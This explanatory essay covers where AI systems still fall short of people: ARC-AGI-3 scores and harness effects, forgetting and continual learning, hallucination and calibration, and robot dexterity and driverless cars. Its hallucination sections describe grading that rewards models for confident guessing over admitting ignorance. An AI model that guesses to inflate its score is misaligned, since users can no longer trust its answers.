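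The score depends on how few actions the model uses. If a typical successful human tester needed *h* actions on a level and the model needed *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with at most a small bonus for beating the human figure. Later levels count for more. A model can therefore complete several levels and still score low. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the last. A model that finishes only the first three levels, using twice the human number of actions on each, gets a quarter of the credit for those levels, which comes to (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10 per cent.

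The human comparison also needs care. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

No leading model reached 1 per cent at the launch. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next pair, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, didn't either. Scores then rose quickly. These are the foundation's own results on games it keeps from public view, with the December figures as Faisal reports them:

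| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

(In March the foundation described its set-up as having no harness, but it already carried each of the model's replies over to the next turn, much as the Standard harness does.)

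### One model, two scores

The two September figures come from the same model on the same day. OpenAI explained in July that the official harness kept the model's visible replies but discarded its private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the oldest part was dropped as well. OpenAI's products keep the private reasoning and summarize a conversation when it gets too long, which is called compaction.

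With these two settings turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own tests. The foundation leaves public-game scores off its official leaderboard because those games are easier than the private ones and developers can prepare for them. In September it began using the Provider Adapter, a harness with the same two features, on its private games.

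ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results at six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level, even with extra reasoning switched off. Under the Standard harness, it scored 62.7 per cent at the highest setting, 17.5 per cent at "low" and 35.2 per cent with none. Oddly, a little reasoning was worse than none, possibly because a model with no private reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

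TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different tests. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large gain for models released within months of each other.

The adapter does not play the games, though TNW's headline could suggest that it does. It contains no strategy or information about the games and only gives the model access to its own earlier thoughts, as every human tester had to theirs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help in July and scored only 38.3 per cent on easier games, so Astra's score required a better model as well as a better memory.

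Other harnesses do contain strategy, including some that researchers hired by the foundation built around three of the public games. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, but it scored 0 on another game with or without the harness. In that case, much of the ability came from the people who wrote the harness, and it didn't carry over to the other game.

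The foundation defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. That ability is reasonable to test, but it is separate from working out an unfamiliar game. The adapter score seems to be better evidence of whether Astra can work out such a game. The Standard score shows that Astra is still rather bad at keeping notes when those notes are all it will remember.

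### Has the training set grown to include the test?

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that models have been trained, deliberately or not, on puzzles like those in versions 1 and 2 of the benchmark. A developer can have a model generate puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the training puzzles cover the whole range so densely that any new puzzle closely resembles ones already used. As evidence, the paper quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta. Those are the standard ARC colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC.

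That is good evidence that Gemini's training included ARC material, though not that it included the private puzzles or their answers. The scores on newly released versions are more revealing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent on version 1 and 0.4 per cent on version 3. Some of the drop was due to the harness, which threw away the model's reasoning, and some to the severe scoring. But people who had never seen the games could finish them, and a model with a general ability to work out new rules should have scored higher.

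Memorized answers can't explain Astra's success on version 3. The designers gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones and rejected games so alike that one short program could solve both. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human tester on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Brute-force trial and error would have taken far more. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient.

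In another harness, which let it write and run code, Astra began a maze game by writing a program to find paths. It added combat rules when guards appeared, and later a model of moving patrols. MYCIN could do nothing with a bacterium its builders had left out, whereas Astra added to its own program during the game. The human testers didn't have these coding tools, so Astra's results in this harness aren't comparable with theirs.

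None of this rules out training on similar games. The foundation warned in its paper that a developer could train on large numbers of generated lookalikes, and outsiders can't inspect what OpenAI trained on. Version 1 lasted about five years before a model did well on it, version 2 less than two, and version 3 just over five months. Better general ability would shorten those periods, but so would developers learning to prepare for this kind of test. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. That is a single case, and the game is a sequel to a well-known one.

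Astra most likely learns the rules of each new game as it plays, but the kind of task is probably familiar. This is much more than critics in 2018 or 2024 thought such systems could do, but less than ARC Prize's standard for AGI, which is acquiring any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it meets this standard, because the games are predictable, have fixed goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world.

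The foundation's paper goes further and argues that these models' reasoning is tied to subjects where they have plenty of knowledge and the answers can be checked, while human reasoning is not. The claim about models fits the history of reward training, but the claim about humans is doubtful, since a doctor who reasons well about infections may reason badly about contracts.

By the standard applied to the other gaps, this one has narrowed. Systems now handle the sentences about John and the girl, the SCAN commands, and the ARC puzzles of 2019 and 2025. They also solve harder problems, but so far only after developers have had months to work on that type of problem. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas rather than applying known ones. If a model already on the market did about as well as people on the day such a test came out, there would be a strong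 case that the gap had closed.

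## Can current systems learn from experience and notice their own errors?

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game as it plays, but it has to work them out again in each new session. Its weights stopped changing when OpenAI finished training it, and almost every other language model on the market is also frozen after training. Developers freeze the weights partly because of a weakness of neural networks that two psychologists described in 1989.

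### The addition experiment

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network to do small sums, an experiment described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). They first trained it on the 17 sums that add one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it got them all right. They then trained it only on the 17 sums that add two. Within five rounds, it got only 20 per cent of the old sums right. After ten it got 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth it got none.

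People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but more slowly. In 1959 the psychologists Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, such as "dax" and "regal", then learn the same syllables with different adjectives. Their memory of the old pairs faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, and it forgot as abruptly as before. Other animals may also forget abruptly. French describes rats that learnt to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8. When the delay went back to 40 seconds, they adjusted no faster than they had to the change to 8, as if they had forgotten the original delay.

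Networks forget like this because all their facts share the same weights. For example, a tiny network might multiply each of two inputs by a weight of 0.5 and add the results. It has learnt fact A, that the output should be 1 when both inputs are 1. We then train it only on fact B, that the output should be 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training lowers the first weight to 0 but doesn't change the second, because the second input is 0. The network gets B right, but its output for A has dropped from 1 to 0.5. Training that alternated between A and B would find weights of 0 and 1, which fit both facts. Training on B alone doesn't correct the error on A, so the second weight stays at 0.5.

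The same sharing lets a network apply what it has learnt to new cases, as the family-tree network did. In the 1990s, researchers reduced forgetting by letting each input activate only a few hidden units, but French reports that such networks generalised less well. But he also reports that if a subject is fairly regular, a network that has already trained on a broad sample of it can learn new examples without losing the old ones.

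Language models have trained on a very broad sample, but they still forget when they learn new material. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues trained one on new trivia facts, and its score on an older set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89 per cent. They then tried a model with a large bank of memory slots and changed only the few slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. It learnt the new facts equally well, and the old score fell by 11 per cent. Developers usually rely on a cruder remedy, mixing old training material with the new. This works for a release every few months, but it is a very expensive way to retain details from a single customer conversation.

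### Where a system can keep what it learns

Suppose an assistant answering questions about a shop's database discovers that electronics prices are in cents and all other prices are in dollars. The simplest way to keep this information is in the prompt, where the model can use it without any change to its weights. A prompt can hold a lot of detail, including a verbatim record of what happened. But the detail is lost when the conversation ends or exceeds the model's length limit, and longer prompts take more computation to process.

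The harness can also save a note, such as "electronics prices are in cents", and add it to later prompts. ChatGPT has had such a memory feature since 2024. Notes persist between sessions, but they contain only what the model or the user could put into words and selected to keep. R1's experts could not list many of the rules they used, and a skill is just as hard to put in a note.

With retrieval, the system keeps the full records, searches them when a question arrives, and copies the best matches into the prompt. The store can be enormous, but the search has to find the right passage, and a pattern spread over a thousand cases may not appear in any single passage.

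Updating a model's weights can preserve skills and loose associations that nobody has written down, without using space in the prompt. But the model may forget things it learnt earlier, and a single mistaken lesson is hard to find and correct in the weights. If many customers share a model, something it learnt from one might also appear in an answer to another.

People disagree about whether saving a note counts as learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, defines learning to include changes to either a system's weights or its stored information. This seems right if we are asking what a system can do, since a person who relies on a diary can still learn from experience. But a system that only saves notes may not be able to do everything that a system with changing weights could.

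### A score of zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. It scores systems on ten broad abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. Both got 0 for long-term memory storage, the only ability for which GPT-5 earned no points.

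To earn those points, a system has to recall things in a new session, with external tools switched off. For example, a tester gives it a 3,000-word story, a phone number or a made-up cipher, and asks about it after 48 hours' worth of other experience. A frozen model with no notes can't pass, however capable it is otherwise, so the score of zero follows almost directly from the rules and doesn't show whether GPT-5 was any closer to passing than GPT-4. The rules give internet search as an example of a tool but leave it unclear whether a chatbot's own memory feature would count as one. As of August 2026, GPT-4 and GPT-5 were the only models with scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' website.

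Others objected to how the ten scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions could be generally intelligent, whatever its total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with geometric means, which fall close to zero if any one ability is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues had themselves warned that a system with 90 points and no memory would have a form of amnesia. But combining the same scores differently can't measure how much a system learns from experience.

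### How much systems gain from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether systems learn from experience, using six series of related problems. In one, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with deliberately obscure table names. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. A system that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries over time. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the system has learnt becomes wrong.

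They ran each system with its past experience and also without it, starting every problem afresh. The gain is the improvement as a share of the room for improvement:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25 per cent. These are the average gains for three models:

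| Model | Whole history in the prompt | Notes written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

The 25.4 per cent figure was the highest for any system. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than software designed to manage memory. Most, but not all, of their comparisons support this. Gemini did slightly better with notes, though the difference was within the margin of error, and GPT-5.4 gained 20.2 per cent with Mem0, a program that extracts and retrieves memories automatically.

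The systems did best where learning mostly meant remembering. In a series of 90 radio scans, they had to map which channels were in use, including those whose transmitters had fallen silent, so a system that remembered earlier scans could easily beat one that saw only the latest. But in a series on disease outbreaks, none of the systems found the pattern that experts had judged learnable, and they seemed to be misled by accidental correlations. Systems also persisted in early mistakes after feedback had exposed them.

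Another problem for GPT-5.4 with its whole history was that almost none of its earlier learning carried over when the series moved on to a new version of the task. The earlier problems were normally still in the prompt and no weights had changed, so the model was making poor use of information it still had rather than forgetting it.

Nobody knows how close to the maximum an ideal learner could get, so we should not read 25 per cent as a quarter of what a person would learn. The series contained only tens of problems, far fewer than a person meets in months of work, and none of the systems updated its weights. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists several other tests that are now available, including sequences of software problems from a single project and forecasts of world events as the news comes in.

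### Are weight updates necessary?

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that "models learn within the context". He suggested developers could train models specifically to do this better, and might also update the weights along the way. Some people think long prompts and good notes will make weight updates unnecessary.

There is a reasonable case that current systems can learn from the material in their context. Several models accept a million word fragments, or roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Much of what a new employee reads in the first month would fit. Astra also learnt the ARC-AGI-3 games very well this way, once the harness preserved its private reasoning.

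In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues call reliance on long prompts a "capability contortion" and argue that it takes a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. Khoja, who worked on that paper, and Hiscott expect continual learning to require a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, perhaps one that makes lasting changes to the model's weights.

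Asawa and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Keeping everything in the prompt was the best method they tested, but even then the systems often failed to use the information in it. A longer prompt wouldn't fix that, and we don't know whether weight updates would. Prompts and notes are probably enough for facts and house rules, but there is only weak evidence that they are enough for skills that people acquire through practice.

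This gap has narrowed. MYCIN could neither learn from its own cases nor take in information about a newly discovered bacterium. A current chatbot can immediately use a paragraph about the bacterium, save a note for next time, and improve somewhat with experience. But the improvement is unreliable, and neural networks trained on one task after another still forget what they learned earlier, much as they did in 1989.

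### Why models guess

A system that repeats a mistake after feedback is learning poorly and has also failed to notice its error. The best-known form of the second failure is hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible falsehood with no sign of doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

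Kalai and colleagues argue that language models' factual errors begin when a model learns to predict text, even if the text contains no mistakes. A birthday follows no pattern, so the model can't work it out from other facts. Suppose that 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate how often the next birthday would belong to someone the text had never mentioned. A model that imitates the text well will therefore guess at a birthday it has no information about roughly a fifth of the time, and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues conclude that such a model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

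They also prove a more general result, by treating the model as a judge of whether statements are valid. If we give it a mixture of half valid statements and half errors, and sort them by the probability it assigns to each, then

rate of errors when writing ≥ about 2 × rate of mistakes when judging.

When facts follow no pattern, the model can only guess whether a statement about them is true. It guesses wrong half the time, and nearly everything it writes about those facts will be false.

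Other errors have different causes. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Reasoning helps here because the question contains the answer, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as a person's birthday.

The theory doesn't predict how often a particular chatbot will be wrong. It assumes error-free training text, and it applies to models before developers train them further. *Innovation* (2026) points out an odder limitation in an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which defined a fact as anything that the source documents might contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it said something true that was not in Wikipedia.

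### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers could train a model to admit that it doesn't know, and a model that answered only from a fixed list of facts would never hallucinate. But most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know." A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by guessing, so it should always guess to maximize its score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. DeepSeek's reward training doesn't give credit for it either.

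Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points, while a right one still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The average score for answering is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3,

which is above zero only if *p* is more than 0.75. Answering therefore pays only when the model is more than 75 per cent confident. To set the threshold at *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1 point for 50 per cent and 9 points for 90 per cent. (The September 2025 text of the paper gives 2 points for 75 per cent, but that is a slip. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.) Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state the threshold in the instructions.

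There is some experimental support for this argument about incentives. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models to give a confidence with each answer, and subtracted from their score the square of the difference between that confidence and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. A wrong answer with 90 per cent confidence lost 0.81 points, while one with 10 per cent confidence lost 0.01. The models' confidence became much more accurate, and they got as many answers right as before. Ordinary right-or-wrong training had made their confidence less accurate.

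### Error and abstention rates

SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI released in 2024, contains 4,326 short factual questions. Graders mark each response as right, wrong or not attempted. The questions are deliberately obscure, and OpenAI selected them partly because GPT-4 got them wrong, so error rates are much higher than in everyday use. In September 2025 OpenAI published these results for two of its small reasoning models without internet access. The last column applies the three-point penalty, per 100 questions:

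| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −56 |

A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors as the newer model. The newer model was clearly more cautious, but not cautious enough, since it got 26 of the 48 questions it attempted wrong. With the penalty, it would have scored better if it had declined all 48.

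Khoja and Hiscott report that the full GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30 per cent of SimpleQA questions. Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often, at close to the human rate. Hendrycks and colleagues require a rate below 5 per cent, but a model that refused every question would meet that, so the error rate is informative only alongside the number of correct answers.

The most accurate model can still be poor at declining to answer when it doesn't know. In November 2025 the company Artificial Analysis introduced a test of 6,000 questions that takes off a point for each wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 53 per cent, but when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88 per cent of the time instead of declining. It therefore answered about 41 per cent of all the questions wrongly and declined about 6 per cent. Developers have since replaced all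 the models tested, so these figures don't describe the newest systems.

### Do models have any measure of their own doubt?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it rates as 70 per cent likely are right. OpenAI found in 2023 that after GPT-4 had learned to predict text, it was very well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Further training that made it a better assistant increased the difference to 7.4 points.

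In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. The larger models' judgements were fairly well calibrated, but less so for unfamiliar kinds of question. Asking the same question several times can also reveal uncertainty. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, which is good evidence that it hadn't learned the right one. But repetition takes more computation and won't expose an error that the model makes every time.

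Models therefore often contain usable information about how likely they are to be wrong, but their answers don't reliably reflect it. An agent that completes half of its longer tasks would be much more useful if it could identify which ones it had completed correctly. Its user could then trust those results, rather than having to limit the agent to the shorter tasks that it completes 80 per cent of the time.

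This gap has narrowed too. MYCIN gave advice on a cholera case without indicating that the case was beyond it, whereas GPT-5-thinking-mini declined more than half of a set of very obscure questions. But 2025 models still gave confident wrong answers to many questions they should have declined, and how often they did so depended heavily on which company trained them.

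## Why have perception and physical skill lagged behind?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that chatbots were much easier to build because they don't need to see or handle objects. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could play checkers or take intelligence tests about as well as adults, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was "difficult or impossible".

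According to Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991), the difficulty of perception and physical skill surprised researchers in the early 1970s, when teams at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and arms to their reasoning programs. The programs could reason at about the level of first-year students, but the best of them took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, Moravec's university had computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a robot that could find and move the pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

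Hans Moravec explained the lag by evolution. Our ancestors' survival has depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain are well organised for both. Everyone has these skills, so we don't notice how hard they are. The kind of reasoning used in chess may be less than 100,000 years old, and he thought people were not very good at it. William Shanks spent years in the nineteenth century calculating 707 digits of π by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months.

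People often turn this observation into a law that whatever is hard for us is easy for machines, and the reverse. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested it. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, so the remaining tasks are bound to fit the law. He is right that this makes the law a poor guide to what machines will do next, but we still need to explain why robots have progressed more slowly than chess programs.

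### Evolution, data or computing power

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, blames a shortage of data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the data used to train a large model of text and images. The figure is plausible because reading 15 trillion word fragments, or about 11 trillion words, would take 86,000 years at 250 words a minute. A robot needs video matched with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the largest such collection he knew of amounted to about one year.

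The two explanations are compatible, since evolution may have given animals what robots now have to learn from data. But they predict different things. If a skill's difficulty depends on its age, machines should master seeing and walking last, because these are far older than the skilled use of hands. If it depends on data, machines should master even an old skill once examples are easy to collect.

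Progress in vision and walking supports Goldberg. Vision is one of the oldest skills on Moravec's list, but machines improved at it dramatically once researchers had ImageNet and graphics processors to train on. For walking, developers can produce unlimited practice in simulation, and Goldberg reports that this works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips. Simulation is notoriously unreliable for handling objects, which depends on friction and tiny deformations that nobody can model accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. On the evolutionary account, walking should have been harder than handling tools because it is much older.

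Moravec also blamed slow hardware. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls concluding in the early 1970s that computers were hopelessly slow for vision. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought they were fast enough and that the field needed new theory. In 1991 Moravec estimated that a billion operations a second would match a human retina and ten trillion a whole brain. A single high-end gaming card now exceeds the larger figure several times over. His estimates may have been far too low, but if they were about right, computing speed no longer explains why robots are clumsy.

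A more direct test would keep the robot and the training method the same, add more movement data, and see whether success in unfamiliar homes keeps rising. In November 2025 Generalist AI reported training on 270,000 hours of manipulation data, about 31 years, and said its models' errors in predicting movements fell steadily as the data grew. That fits the data explanation, but it is the company's own result and doesn't measure success at chores in unfamiliar homes. The company was then adding 10,000 hours a week, and at that rate it would take almost 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data. Robots may need much less data, because they can start from models that have already learnt from text and pictures.

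### From Shakey to the robot models

Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972, was the first mobile robot that planned its own actions. When instructed to push a block into another room, it planned a route and a series of pushes using the General Problem Solver's means-ends analysis. It worked slowly, in a few specially prepared rooms with flat floors and large, plain blocks. Lighthill thought this line of work had largely failed. By 1979, Moravec's robot, a cart with a camera, could cross a cluttered room in about three out of four attempts, but it took five hours to travel 90 feet.

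Factory robots became reliable by repeating the same movements on parts that arrive in the same place. Robots that had to adapt stayed slow. In 2010 a two-armed robot at Berkeley folded all 50 towels it was given, but took about 25 minutes on each. In 2015 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a contest in which 23 robots, guided by people from a distance, had to drive a car, open a door, turn a valve and do five other jobs. Three robots finished all eight, the fastest in 44 minutes, and many fell over.

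Most of the newer systems use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera pictures and an instruction into motor commands. Google trained RT-1 (2022) on about 130,000 demonstrations, which people recorded by operating 13 robots over 17 months. RT-1 carried out 97 per cent of the instructions it had trained on and 76 per cent of new ones. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed its model π0.5 (pi-0.5) tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

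Developers ran those tests themselves, in places they chose. Public demonstrations are even weaker evidence. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests, but people helped operate them remotely.

### What outside tests found

Physical Intelligence released π0.5, so others could test it. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested it and four other models in simulation, without further training, on tasks such as picking up a partly hidden object. None succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on any task. Models with quite different designs tended to fail in the same ways, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps their training data.

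Results on real robots are better, but only after extra training. *HEIR* (2026) found that publicly available models failed so badly in ordinary household scenes that scoring them was uninformative. After training on HEIR's data, three models each attempted 20 pick-and-place tasks three times. The best succeeded in 41 of its 60 attempts, the second in 36, and π0.5 in 22. On RoboChallenge, a shared test of 30 tasks on real robots, the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports a success rate of 45 per cent for its own model and 37 per cent for the next best.

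RoboCasa365 has 365 household tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports 354 successes in 1,500 attempts, or 23.6 per cent, for an entry that the benchmark's maintainer rechecked. The robot moved an object from the sink to the counter in 29 of 30 attempts, but it never managed to fetch toast or arrange tea. In 2021 a writer for IEEE Spectrum thought it laughable to ask a robot for a cup of coffee, and this robot managed the first step, getting a mug into position at the coffee machine, in only 5 of 30 attempts. *CheckVLA* (2026) describes a method that checks the robot's progress as it works, and its developers report an average of 36.1 per cent on the same benchmark.

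Success in one home also does not reliably predict success in another. In *HomeLoop* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 model controlled a robot in a simulated house and passed 11 tasks. Across ten other homes, it failed nine of them at least once, although a hand-written program could do them all. In seven of the eight homes where it faced a task about cooking, the robot turned off the stove while a resident was using it.

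A different approach lets a general language model direct the robot through conventional software, which identifies objects and plans the arm's movements. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in roughly 83 per cent of 1,000 simulated episodes after practice on the tasks. Many of the episodes used objects not shown in the demonstration. A typical episode took 6.4 minutes, about five of them spent waiting for the language model. But in *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in only 53 of 240 attempts at simulated kitchen tasks it had not practised.

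These results suggest that a language model needs little movement data if other software produces the movements. They are weak evidence of how well this would work in homes, because simulated contact is unreliable and the tests can give the model information it wouldn't have in a real kitchen. The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes one such test, in which the model receives the source code of the success check and live readings of whether each condition holds.

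### The long road to driverless taxis

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues in Munich had a van drive itself at up to 96 kilometres an hour on an empty stretch of autobahn. In 1995 their next car went from Munich to Denmark and back, about 1,750 kilometres. It drove itself most of the way, but a person had to intervene every nine kilometres on average.

DARPA then offered prizes for driving with nobody on board. In 2004 no vehicle finished a 142-mile desert course, and the best one got stuck after about seven miles. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2007 six completed a 60-mile course on a closed air base, where they had to handle other traffic and follow California's road rules. Google began its project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million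 Tesla robotaxis the following year. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, 33 years after the autobahn run.

Much of the delay arose because a car that can drive well once may still drive badly too often. A car that has a serious accident every 10,000 miles will complete a 60-mile course without one 99.4 per cent of the time, so finishing the 2007 course was weak evidence of safety. In the mid-2010s Americans had about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. If a driverless car had the same rate *r*, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles would be e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is 3, at about 270 million miles. A company would have to drive that far without a death to show with reasonable confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. The cars also keep meeting situations that nobody has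 recorded before.

Waymo's robotaxi service operated in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026 (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In October, Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles in five of its markets (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard 2026) cites the state regulator's count of 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, and adds that nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger. The cars have no driver, but they get remote help from people when they encounter something unfamiliar.

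A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. This is good evidence, though it comes from the company and predates most of Waymo's expansion. The distance is also too short to compare deaths, since fewer than one would be expected with human drivers. In 2023, however, California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had passed stopped school buses.

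Driving was in some ways an easier problem than kitchen work. Cars with sensors can collect data whenever people drive them, and a car has to avoid touching things, whereas a kitchen robot has to touch almost everything.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks humanoid robots lack a sense of touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticizes companies such as Figure and Tesla for planning to train robots on video of people working with their hands.

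He first extends his reply to Sutton from pictures to speech and text. In each case, he argues, engineers began by putting the data into a form that kept what mattered to people. Speech recognition, for example, used signal processing from the telephone industry, which had found out how much of a voice a listener needs. No comparable technology exists for recording, storing and replaying touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip, and muscles also sense the forces they apply, but video captures none of this information.

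Brooks's best illustration is an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took seven seconds to take a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped matches and took about four times as long. He also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most learn which action to take given what their sensors currently detect, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

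Figure answers that a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does, so it can learn directly from everyday video. Christian Hubicki, who directs a robotics laboratory in Florida, suggested that Tesla's several cameras would capture details such as the positions of finger joints. Neither reply addresses force, which a camera can show only indirectly, as when a sponge flattens. Goldberg adds that recovering precise hand movements from ordinary video is itself an unsolved problem.

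A better reply comes from robot results showing that some dexterous tasks don't require a sense of touch. The roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed tasks that any eight-year-old can do, partly to expose robots' lack of touch. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence retrained a model on some of them, including washing a greasy pan and using a key, and reported success in about half of its attempts. Its robots relied on cameras and had no sense of touch in their fingers. However, half is a poor rate for tasks this ordinary, and the company ran the test itself.

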